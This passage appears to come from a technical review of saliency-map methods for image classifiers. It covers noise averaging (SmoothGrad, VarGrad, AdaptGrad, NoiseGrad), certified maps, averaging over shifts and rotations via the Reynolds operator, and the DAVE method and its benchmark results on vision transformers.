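Averaged maps often look less grainy. Mehrpanah and colleagues report that in practice networks tend to respond to fine spatial detail with fast variation along the pixel-value axis too, and averaging suppresses that variation. The reduction in grain depends on this tendency of trained networks and is not guaranteed by the convolution.

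How clearly the patch grid shows through depends on the number of copies. Write the map of copy i as G + Rᵢ, where G is the part common to all copies and Rᵢ is the part that varies with the noise and averages to zero. The average over n copies is

G + (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

The standard deviation of the second term falls as 1/√n, to 14 per cent of its original size after 50 copies and 10 per cent after 100, so doubling the number of copies from 50 brings little visible improvement. *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows an example map from VGG16 settling at around 50 to 70 copies. The common part G does not shrink, and it contains both the object's outline and any grid present in every copy.

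Averaging can make a grid easier to see. If the grid has a strength of 1 and the varying part has a standard deviation of 5, the grid is hard to make out in a single map. Averaging 50 copies reduces that standard deviation to 0.7, so the grid, still at 1, stands out. This fits the observations of Wróbel and colleagues, who single out SmoothGrad among the older methods for its patch grid in three ViTs. They compare the methods only through pictures, so we can't tell whether the grid was stronger than in the raw gradient or just less hidden.

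### Squares and variances

Two variants keep the noisy copies but replace the mean with another statistic. SmoothGrad-Squared squares each derivative before averaging. VarGrad, which *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) defines alongside SmoothGrad, takes the variance of the derivatives across the copies. The three are linked by a standard identity:

mean of squares = (mean)² + variance

SmoothGrad-Squared is therefore the square of the SmoothGrad map plus the VarGrad map.

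Seo and colleagues prove that VarGrad depends only on higher derivatives, not on the gradient at the image, so it does not measure sensitivity. In the three-pixel model from the opening section, S = 2x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃, the gradient is the same for every noisy copy, so SmoothGrad gives (2, −1, 3) and SmoothGrad-Squared gives (4, 1, 9), but VarGrad gives zero for every pixel. Sarpong and Commey accurately describe VarGrad as highlighting features whose gradient is locally unstable, but they also describe both SmoothGrad and VarGrad as estimates of a smoothed model's gradient, which is true only of SmoothGrad.

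Neither variant is likely to remove a grid that comes from the patch projection. In the earlier strip of pixels with E = (3, 1), the left pixel of each patch has three times the gradient of the right one in every copy. Its squared gradient and variance are therefore nine times as large, which increases the contrast within the patch. VarGrad would remove a grid that added the same fixed amount to the gradient in every copy, but the projection multiplies the token gradients.

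Mehrpanah and colleagues favour squared gradients, partly because signed gradients from different noise levels can cancel. They also prove that SmoothGrad-Squared can contradict itself, ranking one pixel above another at one noise level and below it at the next. Their proof uses a toy model in which every pixel has the same total influence but acts at its own frequency. In the notation used here, a pixel's value is proportional to

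w² × exp(−2σ²w²)

For σ = 0.01, a slow pixel with w = 5 gets 24.9 and a fast one with w = 20 gets 369. With the same model and image, raising σ to 0.15 reduces the slow pixel's value to 8.1 and the fast one's to practically zero.

This formula fails for a plain sine wave, however. The squared derivative, w² cos²(wx), is never negative, so positive and negative values cannot cancel. Its exact average is

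(w²/2) × (1 + exp(−2σ²w²) cos(2wx))

which tends to w²/2 under strong noise, not to zero. The ranking can still reverse. Let the slow pixel sit where its wave is steepest and the fast one at the top of a crest, where its derivative is zero. Their exact values are 24.9 and 15.4 for σ = 0.01, but 16.6 and 200 for σ = 0.15. More noise now favours the fast pixel, the opposite of what happens in the published proof. The warning about contradictory rankings holds, but squaring also undoes much of the suppression of fast ripples, because the variance term retains them.

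Mehrpanah and colleagues propose SpectralLens, which averages SmoothGrad-Squared maps over noise levels between 0 and 1, and a rule that selects one noise level for each image. Both remove the user's arbitrary choice of noise level and make maps easier to compare between studies. But the range of noise levels is itself a convention, and a different range could produce a different ranking.

### Noise outside the pixel range, and noise on the weights

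Gaussian noise is unbounded, so adding it can push pixel values outside their valid range. Zhou, Wang and colleagues added noise with a σ of 20 per cent of the pixel range to 1,000 photographs, using 50 copies of each. On average, 12.62 per cent of the noisy values fell outside the valid range, and every photograph was affected. The probability depends on brightness, rising from about 1 per cent for a value in the middle of the range to 50 per cent for a value at either limit.

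AdaptGrad instead sets the noise level for each pixel value according to its distance from the nearer end of the allowed range. At the recommended setting, σ is that distance divided by about 2.24, so few noisy values fall outside the range. If values run from 0 to 1, a value of 0.5 gets a σ of 0.22, a value of 0.1 gets 0.045, and a black pixel gets no noise.

The adjustment introduces a new unevenness, because it smooths dark pixels less than brighter ones. By the damping formula, a ripple with w = 20 disappears almost entirely at a pixel value of 0.5, but 67 per cent of it survives at 0.1. A dark pixel can therefore look more important than a mid-grey one simply because it was smoothed less. The surrogate also changes with the image, since the noise levels are set from the image's pixel values.

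Zhou, Wang and colleagues attribute the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to values outside the valid range. This is plausible because networks are never trained on such values, but they are also rarely trained on noisy photographs whose values are all valid. Their main numerical evidence is a sparseness score, which is higher when a map concentrates on fewer pixels. On VGG16, AdaptGrad scored 0.561, SmoothGrad 0.533 and the raw gradient 0.542. These scores describe how the maps look, and the researchers call them an indirect evaluation. They tested no vision transformers, so AdaptGrad's effect on patch grids is unknown.

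NoiseGrad keeps the image fixed and multiplies the network's weights by random factors with a mean of 1. It then computes the gradient for each slightly altered network and averages the results. Differentiation and averaging can be done in either order here too, so the map is the gradient of the altered networks' average score. FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the image. Zhou, Ma and colleagues derive all three methods from the same formula, smoothing a different set of variables in each case.

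Unlike input noise, NoiseGrad also changes a ViT's patch projection E from one copy of the model to the next. But the random factors that multiply the weights have a mean of 1, so the average projection is still E. The patch borders do not move either, so there is little reason to expect the grid to disappear.

### What certified maps guarantee

Averaging also limits how much a small change in the image can alter the map. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound for SmoothGrad that is proportional to the score's largest gradient divided by σ, so doubling σ halves the bound. The bound applies to the whole map and does not show which pixels are stable.

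*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* provides a guarantee for individual pixels, and it works with any attribution method:

1. Make 100 noisy copies of the image with σ = 0.15 and compute a map for each.
2. In each map, label the pixels with the highest K per cent of scores "important" and the rest "unimportant".
3. Certify a pixel's label if a statistical test shows that the label would occur in more than 75 per cent of all possible noisy copies. Otherwise, abstain.

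A certified label stays the same under any alteration of the image with a Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squared changes) below 0.10. This radius is σ times 0.67, the value below which a standard normal variable falls 75 per cent of the time. The guarantee holds with 99.9 per cent confidence rather than certainty because it rests on a finite sample. It covers only the result of the vote, so the map of the noise-free image may label the pixel differently.

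The radius is small for a whole picture. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, it permits a change of 0.10 in one value, or about 0.00026 in all 150,528 values at once. Even so, ordinary gradient maps rarely qualified. On ResNet-18, a convolutional network, nearly every pixel of the plain gradient map ended in an abstention. RISE, which hides random parts of the image and records the score, gave the most stable pixel-level maps. LRP, which passes the score back through the network by special rules, came second.

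A certificate guarantees that an attribution map is stable but does not guarantee that it is faithful to the model. An attribution method that returned the same map for every image would have every pixel certified. When the researchers computed gradient maps at the last spatial layer of ResNet-18 instead of at the input, the maps were almost constant, grid-like patterns and were among the most certifiable of all. On composites of four photographs, however, they located the photograph of the target class no better than chance. Deleting the certified pixels still sharply reduced the network's confidence, which the researchers attribute to the damage from cutting a grid of holes into the picture.

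## Theory of averaging over shifts, flips and rotations

Added noise leaves the patch borders where they are, so a fixed grid stays in the average. Transformation averaging moves the image between copies instead. A strip of twelve pixels, numbered 0 to 11, is enough to work out when this removes a grid. Suppose a model cuts the strip into patches of four, and its saliency map has the value 1 at the first pixel of every patch, whatever the image. An object at pixel 6 adds a bump of height 1, which moves with the object. The map is then

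(1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0)

and the object looks just like another grid line.

Shifting the image one pixel to the right, with the last pixel wrapping around to the left edge, moves the bump to pixel 7 but leaves the grid lines at 0, 4 and 8. Moving the map back by one pixel returns the bump to 6 and puts the lines at 3, 7 and 11. The same procedure puts the lines at 2, 6 and 10 for a two-pixel shift and at 1, 5 and 9 for a three-pixel shift. Over the four shifts from 0 to 3, every pixel has a grid line exactly once. The average is 0.25 everywhere except at pixel 6, where it is 1.25, so the grid is flat and the bump still rises 1 above its surroundings.

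The choice of shifts matters more than their number. Shifts of 0 and 4 put the lines on the same pixels, so averaging those two maps leaves the lines unchanged. A flip also keeps the patch borders in place, but it reverses each patch's pattern from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 0, 0, 1). Averaging the two gives (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), a fainter grid with twice as many lines.

Averaging spreads the grid out but preserves its total, so 0.25 remains at every pixel. No background remains only if the grid's positive and negative values cancel. A constant background is harmless in a plain gradient map. But if the last step multiplies the map by the image, the background becomes a faint copy of the photograph, which a viewer could mistake for detail that the model used.

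This kind of averaging assumes that the unwanted global pattern stays fixed in the frame while the attribution moves with the image. In slides for a talk on DAVE, Wróbel and colleagues state these assumptions as a working hypothesis about well-trained models. The strip satisfies both exactly, but a ViT can satisfy them only approximately, because its patch projection multiplies the token gradients instead of adding a fixed grid to them.

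### The Reynolds operator

The general form of this average comes from group theory. A group of transformations is a set that includes doing nothing, the reverse of every transformation in it, and the result of applying any two of them in succession. The twelve wrapped shifts of the strip form a group. For example, a shift of 7 followed by a shift of 8 is a shift of 15, which has the same effect as a shift of 3.

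For a group G with |G| members, the Reynolds operator turns any attribution method M into a new one:

R(M)(x) = (1/|G|) × the sum of g⁻¹M(gx) over all g in G

The new method is exactly equivariant, however irregular M is. To prove this, apply it to an image that some member h of the group has already moved:

R(M)(hx) = (1/|G|) × the sum of g⁻¹M(ghx) over all g in G

Let k = gh, so that g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹. As g runs through the group, k also takes each value in the group exactly once. The sum is therefore h applied to the sum of k⁻¹M(kx), and R(M)(hx) = hR(M)(x). The proof depends on using the whole group with equal weights, since otherwise replacing g with k could change which transformations are in the sum or how they are weighted.

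*Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (2024) gives the same formula for machine-learning models in general and warns that the full sum can take too much computation to be practical. A 224 × 224 pixel image has 50,176 wrapped shifts, before counting flips. *Group Averaging for Physics Applications* (2025) approximates the sum with random members of the group, as DAVE does.

A well-chosen subset of transformations sometimes gives exactly the same average as the whole group. On the strip, four shifts flatten the grid as completely as all twelve. *Equivariant and Invariant Reynolds Networks* (2021) introduces the term "Reynolds design" for a subset that does this for a particular function. For a pattern that repeats exactly every 16 pixels in both directions, 16 × 16 = 256 shifts are enough. The gradient map of a real ViT does not repeat exactly, partly because each patch has its own positional embedding.

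The Reynolds operator is also a projection, so applying it a second time changes nothing. *Dimensionless machine learning* (2022), following a 2021 result by Elesedy and Zaidi, explains that averaging a function over a group gives the nearest invariant function, measured by squared distance over the data. *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) uses the corresponding result for equivariant functions to show that averaging cannot increase the expected squared error if the correct answer is itself equivariant.

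The strip illustrates the guarantee. Suppose the correct map is the bump alone. The raw map is wrong by 1 at three pixels, so its squared error is 3. The averaged map is wrong by 0.25 at twelve pixels, so its squared error is 12 × 0.0625 = 0.75. The difference, 2.25, equals the squared size of what averaging removed.

Two conditions limit how far this guarantee applies to photographs. The first is that every transformed copy must be as common in the data as the original. This is roughly true of left-right flips but not of wrapped shifts, since photographs don't continue from the right edge to the left. The second, more serious condition is that the correct map must move with the image. If "correct" means the true rate at which the score responds to each pixel of this image, the raw gradient already has zero error, and averaging can only increase it. The guarantee therefore helps only if there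 is a separate reason to expect the correct map to be equivariant.

### When a map should move with the image

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* that if a transformation never changes a model's output, a faithful explanation has to reflect that symmetry. A saliency map should be equivariant, meaning that it transforms in the same way as the input. An explanation that has no position, such as a list of influential training images or of concepts present in the picture, should be invariant, meaning that it does not change.

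Their equivariance score measures how well a method meets this requirement. For each transformation in the group, they compute the map of the transformed image, transform the map of the original image, and take the cosine similarity of the two. Cosine similarity is 1 if two maps agree up to a positive factor and 0 if they have nothing in common. The score is the average similarity over the group. On the strip, the raw map's similarity is 1 for shifts of 0, 4 and 8, 0.25 for odd shifts, and 0.41 for the remaining shifts, which put the object on a grid line. Its score is therefore about 0.48, and averaging the maps over all shifts raises the score to 1.

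Crabbé and van der Schaar also propose repairing explanations that fail by averaging the explanations of all transformed inputs, without moving them back. This produces invariance, which is right for concepts and training examples. In their experiments on heartbeat recordings and small pictures of clothing, the invariance of concept detectors rose steadily with the number of transformations and became perfect once they used the whole group. Saliency maps, however, need to be moved back before averaging. Without that step, averaging over all twelve shifts of the strip would leave the grid at full height and smear the bump into 1/12 at every pixel, which is the opposite of what is wanted.

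They advise enforcing invariance only if the model itself is invariant. They also prove that if a model is exactly invariant to a transformation that only rearranges pixels, its gradient is already equivariant to that transformation. Averaging gradients over such transformations therefore changes nothing when the model is exactly invariant. A fixed grid in an ordinary gradient map means that the model is not exactly shift-invariant, so averaging that removes the grid relies on a false assumption.

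A classifier with nearly invariant predictions need not have nearly equivariant saliency maps. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested this on image networks designed to be largely unaffected by rotations and reflections. The networks' predictions stayed almost invariant throughout training, but the equivariance of their gradients collapsed. Similarly, the predictions of a convolutional network trained on randomly shifted pictures hardly depended on the shift, but its saliency maps clearly did.

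Differentiation amplifies fast ripples in the score, so even small ones can produce a bright grid in the saliency map. A bright grid may therefore come from a part of the model that hardly affects its answers. This is a good reason to average if the reader wants to know about large effects on the score. It doesn't show that any particular grid comes from small ripples, and measuring the grid in the map can't show this either, because a slow, substantial change in the score could make the grid just as bright.

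### The gradient of a model averaged over moved images

For wrapped shifts and flips, an averaged gradient map has an exact interpretation, whether or not the model is invariant. Each of these transformations rearranges the pixels without changing their values, so we can write it as a permutation matrix P, which has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. The inverse of P is its transpose, P⁻¹ = Pᵀ.

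Let S̄ be the average class score over the transformed copies of an image:

S̄(x) = average of S(Px)

By the chain rule, the gradient of S(Px) with respect to x is Pᵀ∇S(Px). Replacing Pᵀ by P⁻¹ and averaging gives

∇S̄(x) = average of P⁻¹∇S(Px)

The right-hand side is transformation averaging applied to the input gradient, so the averaged map is exactly the gradient of the surrogate model S̄. Unlike the equivariance proof, this argument doesn't need a complete group or equal weights. It works for any selection of shifts and flips, provided the gradient exists at every transformed copy of the input.

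A model with four pixels and patches of two makes a short check. Let the score be

S = 3x₁ + x₂ + 3x₃ + x₄

so the raw gradient is (3, 1, 3, 1). After a wrapped shift of one pixel to the right, the model reads the image (x₄, x₁, x₂, x₃) and returns 3x₄ + x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃. The average of the two scores is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃ + 2x₄, with the gradient (2, 2, 2, 2). Averaging the realigned maps (3, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 1, 3) gives the same result. The grid has gone, but the original model really does respond three times as strongly to the first pixel of a patch as to the second.

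With the score 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 3x₃ − 3x₄, the shifted copy gets the same score with the opposite sign, so S̄ is zero for every image and the averaged map is blank. A trained ViT is not linear, and its scores will seldom cancel this completely. But the example shows that transformation averaging is not guaranteed to remove only the grid and leave the model's use of the image intact.

The surrogate S̄ can also be used to make predictions. Practitioners often average a classifier's predictions over shifted or flipped copies of the input to improve accuracy, and *Group Averaging for Physics Applications* does the same with trained physics models. If S̄ makes the decisions, the averaged gradient is the true gradient of the model in use. The mismatch arises when the original ViT makes the decision from a single image but the map describes S̄.

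### How DAVE builds its map

Wróbel and colleagues presented DAVE at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. The method starts by separating the gradient into two parts. They write each layer of a ViT as

F(X) = L(X)X + B

where X is the layer's input, B is a constant bias, and L(X) is a linear map that itself depends on X. In self-attention, L(X) contains the attention weights and the learned matrices that transform the tokens. In normalisation, which rescales each token, it contains the scale. In an activation function, it contains the gate, a number that multiplies each value. The product rule then gives the layer's derivative as

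L(X) + (the derivative of L at X) applied to X

The first term is the layer's effective transformation. The second, which Wróbel and colleagues call operator variation, measures how L would change if the input changed slightly.

The activation function Swish is an example with a single input. It multiplies x by a gate φ(x), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At x = 1, the gate and the output are both 0.73, and the derivative is φ(x) + xφ′(x) = 0.73 + 0.20 = 0.93. The effective transformation keeps only the first term, φ(x) = 0.73. Multiplying it by the input gives the exact output, 0.73, while multiplying the full derivative by the input gives 0.93.

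DAVE discards the second term because differentiation amplifies fast ripples in a gate just as it does in the score. Wróbel and colleagues illustrate this with a toy function. For real networks, their evidence is visual, including ICML slides that compare maps with and without the term for photographs of a giant panda, a monarch butterfly and an airliner.

Discarding the term can also remove a real effect on the score. For example, a network might compute the score x₁x₂ by using the first pixel as a gate and the second as the value that passes through it. For pixel values (0.5, 0.8), the score is 0.4 and the gradient is (0.8, 0.5). With the gate held fixed, the effective transformation is (0, 0.5), and multiplying by the input gives (0, 0.4). These entries add up to the score, but the first pixel gets no credit, even though setting it to zero would make the score zero. Similarly, pixels that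 steer attention towards a patch in a ViT get credit only for any content they pass on, not for the steering.

Wróbel and colleagues expect the later averaging to restore the stable part of this dependence. Averaging over noisy copies does not restore it in this example, because the first pixel gets a zero in every copy. Unlike the gradient, which depends only on the function, the effective transformation also depends on how the network computes that function. A network that computed the same product with the two roles exchanged would have the same gradient, but its effective transformation would be (0.8, 0).

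One modified forward and backward pass gives the effective transformation of the whole network, as one number for every pixel value, so there is no need to write out these large matrices. Each layer receives two copies of its input. It computes the attention weights, scales and gates from the first copy and applies them to the second. The software blocks backpropagation through the first copy, so the backward pass treats the weights, scales and gates as constants. The network's output does not change because the two copies are identical.

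The complete procedure is as follows:

1. Add random noise to the image and apply a random transformation τ.
2. Run the modified forward pass and read off the score of the class to be explained.
3. Backpropagate that score to the pixels to get the effective transformation for this copy.
4. Apply τ⁻¹ to the result and add it to a running total.
5. After the last draw, divide the total by the number of draws and multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the original image.

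For shifts and flips, the averaged-model identity has a counterpart in DAVE. If we treat τ as an extra linear layer in front of the ViT, each term that step 4 adds up is the effective transformation of the enlarged network. In the talk slides, Wróbel and colleagues also describe each transformation as another layer. DAVE therefore describes the same surrogate as an averaged gradient does, a classifier that averages its scores over many altered copies of the input, but with the attention weights, scales and gates held fixed.

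With only shifts and flips and no noise, the entries of the final map sum to the average score of the transformed copies, minus the contribution of the network's constants. In a ViT, these constants include the positional embeddings and the ordinary biases. The talk slides list the missing bias contributions among the method's unsolved problems.

DAVE combines flips, rotations and wrapped shifts with noise of mixed strengths for ordinary ViTs. A single noise level of 0.2 was enough for B-cos networks, whose architecture is meant to make their weights readable as explanations.

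Wróbel and colleagues chose the rotation range by experiment. They rotated 6,000 ImageNet photographs, fed them to three ViTs and recorded how much the predicted probability of the target class changed. The changes were smaller within 20 degrees of upright, so they treated rotations in this range as leaving the image effectively the same for the model. They tested sensitivity to noise in the same way, but report no such test for shifts. Given Crabbé and van der Schaar's results, a stable probability is also weak evidence that the gradients move with the image.

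Averaging also works with other attribution methods. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) adds it to a variant of LRP, a rule-based method that passes a score back through the network, and reports that it removes the same grid from the maps of a ViT-B/16. At the method's default settings, averaging over 50 transformed copies raised the localisation score only from 0.509 to 0.520. It also made the maps less faithful as measured by a deletion test, where the score rose from 6.97 to 7.72 (lower is better).

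### How much of a 16-pixel grid remains

For a 224-pixel image, DAVE's shifts run from 22 pixels left to 22 pixels right, which makes 45 possible shifts in each direction. Suppose the grid is a sine wave across the image with a period of 16 pixels. Averaging the realigned waves over all 45 shifts multiplies the wave's height by

sin(45π/16) / (45 × sin(π/16)) = 0.556 / 8.78 = 0.063

so about 6 per cent of the grid remains. The result is not zero because 45 is not a multiple of 16, so some phases of the grid occur more often than others.

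Counting gives a similar result for thin grid lines. Suppose the map has a line of height 1 in every sixteenth column. Over the 45 shifts, a line falls on most columns three times, but only twice on three columns near the middle of each patch. The average is therefore 3/45 = 0.067 on most columns and 2/45 = 0.044 on those three. Averaging has reduced the lines of height 1 to a difference of 0.022 between columns.

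A wider range of shifts can leave more of the sine wave. With shifts of up to 8 pixels either way, 17 in all, 5.9 per cent of its original height remains. With up to 11 pixels, 22 per cent remains, and bright and dark change places. With up to 22 pixels, 6 per cent remains. Any run of 16 consecutive shifts, such as 8 to the left through 7 to the right, works best because it removes every pattern with a period of exactly 16 pixels.

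These figures assume that each shift occurs equally often. DAVE draws its shifts at random, and with 50 draws some phases will occur more often than others by chance. Shifts alone then typically leave a remainder of about 15 per cent, so this random variation matters more than the exact limit of 22 pixels.

Shifts break up the grid equally well everywhere in the image, but rotation has less effect near the centre. Turning an image by 20 degrees moves a pixel by about 0.35 times its distance from the centre. A pixel 112 pixels from the centre moves 39 pixels, more than two patches, but one 10 pixels away moves only 3.5. Rotation alone would therefore leave much of the grid intact near the centre, where photographs often have their subject.

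### Limits of the local average

Rotations of up to 20 degrees do not form a group, since two turns of 15 degrees make one of 30. The same is true of shifts of up to 22 pixels. DAVE's average is therefore not a Reynolds projection. Applying a projection a second time changes nothing, but one round of DAVE's averaging leaves 6.3 per cent of the sine wave, and a second round would leave 6.3 per cent of that, or 0.4 per cent. Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge this and call their operator "Reynolds-inspired". They restrict the range on purpose, because the network may respond differently to a picture turned by 90 degrees.

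The theorem about the local average is modest. If the maps already move perfectly with the image, averaging preserves them. For any other maps, the average is no larger than the original, provided each transformation preserves their overall size. This second result holds because an average of several vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them, and it doesn't guarantee that the grid shrinks. For example, averaging over shifts of 0 and 16 pixels satisfies the theorem but leaves a 16-pixel grid unchanged. The case for DAVE's settings therefore rests on calculations like the ones above and on the published maps.

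The size bound also applies to a collection of images as a whole, so individual images can violate it. If the gradient is nearly zero at the original image but large at its shifted copies, the averaged map will be larger than the raw one.

Rotation adds an error that wrapped shifts and flips avoid. *REViT* (2026), which proposes a transformer built to respect rotations and reflections, illustrates how this depends on the angle. A 90-degree rotation moves each pixel exactly onto another's position, so every value is preserved. After a 45-degree rotation, the new positions fall between the old pixels, and the software has to mix neighbouring values. Nearly all of DAVE's rotations need this mixing. Where a new position falls midway between four pixels, a single pixel of value 1 in the map becomes four pixels of 0.25, and a checkerboard of +1 and −1 cancels to zero. Unlike noise averaging, this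 mixing blurs the map spatially, and it can remove fine detail whether or not that detail is an artefact.

The mixing also breaks the averaged-model identity. If A is the matrix of a rotation with interpolation, the chain rule uses Aᵀ to map the gradient back to the original image. DAVE's published algorithm instead rotates the map back with τ⁻¹, which is close to Aᵀ but generally not equal to it. Treating the rotation as a layer, as the talk proposes, and backpropagating through it would give the exact result. A square image also loses its corners when rotated within its frame, and rotating it back cannot recover them.

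Wrapped shifts lose no pixels, but they create a seam inside the shifted image where the photograph's right edge meets its left. The network may respond to this seam as it would to the outline of an object. Shifting the saliency map back always returns the seam to the border, so any response to it accumulates there, just as the response to a real object accumulates at the object's location.

Finally, little in a ViT's design makes it treat a moved image the same way as the original. *REViT* notes that ordinary ViTs have no components that enforce equivariance to rotation. For wrapped shifts by whole patches, the positional embeddings are the obstacle. Without them, such a shift would only reorder the tokens, and the class token would collect the same information as before. Shifts smaller than a patch also change what each patch contains.

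As a result, the network may use different parts of the object in different copies. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* that a model can keep its answer after a flip or rotation but base it on another region. They look for the regions that support a prediction by testing combinations of regions on the model, and they train the model to use the corresponding regions in the moved image. Their measure of stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27 on a ViT-B/16. The low starting value suggests that the evidence often fails to move with the image, although some of the instability may come from the search for regions.

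Suppose a ViT recognises a dog by its ear in the original photograph and by its tail in the flipped copy. The average of the two realigned maps marks both at half strength. This is right for the surrogate, which uses both copies, but the map is meant to explain the original photograph, where the network did not use the tail. Averaging can also weaken a real cue if the network uses it only at a particular place in the frame. Jiao and colleagues warn that even close agreement between maps does not prove that a model relies on corresponding evidence. Averaging forces the maps to agree without changing the model, so an averaged map's high equivariance score does not show whether the model itself is consistent.

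## Localisation and deletion tests on vision transformers

Averaging over transformations makes a saliency map move with the image by construction, so other tests are needed to show whether the map is any good. Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on four standard ViTs, all with 16-pixel patches and 224-pixel images. ViT-B, DeiT-B and DeiT III-B learned to classify from labelled photographs. DINO-B learned its features without labels, so they froze it and trained one linear layer on its class token to classify images. They also tested two B-cos networks.

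### Grids of four photographs

The grid pointing game uses composite images. Wróbel and colleagues built 500 of them from ImageNet photographs, each with two rows of two. The four photographs show different classes, and the model had classified each correctly with high confidence. For each class, the score is

grid score = positive mass in that class's photograph / positive mass in the whole composite

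If the map for "tiger" has a positive mass of 6 in the tiger's quarter and 2, 1 and 1 in the other three, the grid score is 60 per cent. A map that spreads its mass evenly scores 25 per cent. The preprint's main text describes the test as a check on the brightest location, but the formula in its appendix uses the share of mass.

The energy pointing game uses single photographs and measures the share of the saliency map's positive mass that falls inside ImageNet's hand-drawn box around the object. The table gives the grid score first and the box score second, both in per cent.

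| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT III-B | DINO-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 32.67 / 55.33 | 30.25 / 62.72 | 30.01 / 67.32 | 33.28 / 69.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.27 / 56.02 | 30.18 / 60.78 | 31.48 / 68.10 | 33.13 / 70.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 39.86 / 58.51 | 36.11 / 64.22 | 31.68 / 68.12 | 36.98 / 72.15 |
| LeGrad | 47.71 / 80.06 | 42.58 / 77.83 | 34.62 / 77.54 | 28.96 / 82.26 |
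| AttnLRP | 58.40 / 60.75 | 54.63 / 68.16 | 53.84 / 77.65 | 37.49 / 75.98 |
| Chefer-LRP | 54.98 / 80.82 | 55.47 / 79.62 | 52.27 / 81.94 | 49.99 / 81.56 |
| DAVE | 60.19 / 78.60 | 63.52 / 82.23 | 65.76 / 82.43 | 51.33 / 83.38 |

Integrated Gradients averages the gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the photograph. LeGrad and Chefer-LRP combine attention maps with their gradients to score whole patches. The researchers enlarged these scores smoothly to the size of the image. AttnLRP adds special rules for attention to LRP.

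DAVE has the highest grid score on every model. It leads the next best method by 8.05 points on DeiT-B and 11.92 on DeiT III-B, but by only 1.79 on ViT-B and 1.35 on DINO-B. If scores typically vary by 20 points between composites, a mean over 500 composites has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the two small leads could easily depend on which photographs went into the composites. The comparison also somewhat favours DAVE, because Wróbel and colleagues chose its rotation range and noise levels using photographs from the ImageNet validation set, which also supplied the test images, but ran the other methods at their default settings.

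Noise averaging alone hardly changes the grid score. Compared with gradient times input, SmoothGrad gains 1.60 points on ViT-B and loses 0.07 on DeiT-B, though the two rows probably differ in more than the noise, because SmoothGrad does not multiply by the input by default. If speckle were the main problem, the gain should be much larger. Suppose the correct map is 1 throughout the correct quarter and 0 elsewhere, and every pixel also carries random speckle with a standard deviation of 5. With negative values counted as zero, pixels then average about 2.5 in the correct quarter and 2.0 in the others, which gives a grid score of 30 per cent, close to what the gradient maps achieve. Averaging 50 copies with independent speckle would reduce the standard deviation to 0.7 and raise the score to 55 per cent.

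SmoothGrad stays near 30. Much of the mass in the wrong photographs therefore seems to appear in every noisy copy, as a patch grid would, unless the noise also weakens the response to the right photograph.

By the same calculation, averaging each pixel with 49 of its neighbours in a single map would also reduce the speckle to 0.7, so plain blurring could raise the grid score from 30 to 55 per cent without adding any information about the model. LeGrad and Chefer-LRP already have some of this advantage because they give each patch a single score, and DAVE blurs its maps slightly when it rotates them. A blurred version of gradient times input would be a useful control.

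### How much a good localisation score means

In the grid test, the correct map is only partly known. The tiger should be the main reason for the "tiger" score, so a map that favours another photograph is probably wrong. But self-attention connects all four photographs, so the retriever in the next quarter can raise or lower the "tiger" score, and a faithful map would show this. The test also does not measure precision within a photograph, since a map that filled the tiger's quarter with a uniform value would score 100 per cent.

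The box score makes the stronger assumption that the model looks at the object, which is false for the network that recognises ships by the water. Its chance level is also high, because an even map scores the share of the image that the box covers. Nishankar and colleagues found that this share averaged 59 per cent across 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines. Wróbel and colleagues used different boxes, but if these cover about as much of the image, gradient times input on ViT-B does no better than an even map.

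ViT-B is also the only standard model on which DAVE does not have the best box score. It scores 78.60, behind Chefer-LRP at 80.82 and LeGrad at 80.06. On the other three models, DAVE leads by 0.49 to 2.61 points.

On DINO-B, LeGrad places 82.26 per cent of its mass inside the box, the second-best result on that model, but only 28.96 per cent in the right quarter of a composite, which is close to the 25 per cent expected by chance. A map can therefore locate objects well but give almost no information about why the model chose one class over another. This makes DAVE's good grid scores more informative than its good box scores.

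Nishankar and colleagues first checked whether each map's brightest pixel fell inside the object's box, and Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 on Swin-B. They then used a stricter test, measuring the share of the map's mass inside the object's exact outline, and the same maps scored 0.51. No method exceeded 0.60 on any model in this second test. They conclude that testing with boxes had made Grad-CAM look much better at locating objects than it is. That is probably right, but the second test replaced both the box with an outline and the brightest pixel with the whole map.

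The chance levels for the outlines and boxes also seem oddly far apart. The outlines cover 18 per cent of the image on average and the boxes cover 59 per cent, so a typical object would fill less than a third of its box. Several separate objects in one photograph can produce such a gap, but it is large enough that both figures are best treated as approximate.

### B-cos networks and the convolutional stem

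A B-cos network comes with its own explanation, the effective transformation multiplied by the input. Training pushes the weights in its layers to line up with the input. Wróbel and colleagues tested two of these networks. One begins with a convolutional stem, a few ordinary convolutional layers placed before the transformer, and the other cuts the image directly into patches. The grid score is again listed first.

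| Method | Without stem | With stem |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 55.71 / 65.29 | 55.38 / 66.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 57.98 / 65.33 | 57.68 / 67.75 |
| SmoothGrad | 60.27 / 68.16 | 61.30 / 69.59 |
| Built-in explanation | 79.67 / 69.41 | 87.66 / 75.61 |
| DAVE | 84.00 / 78.55 | 88.43 / 79.63 |

The stem raises the grid score of the built-in explanation by 7.99 points. With DAVE, the difference between the networks with and without a stem shrinks to 4.43 points. The difference in box score shrinks from 6.20 points to 1.08. In slides for a talk, Wróbel and colleagues describe this as reducing the dependence on a stem. They consider that dependence undesirable because most modern ViTs do not have a stem.

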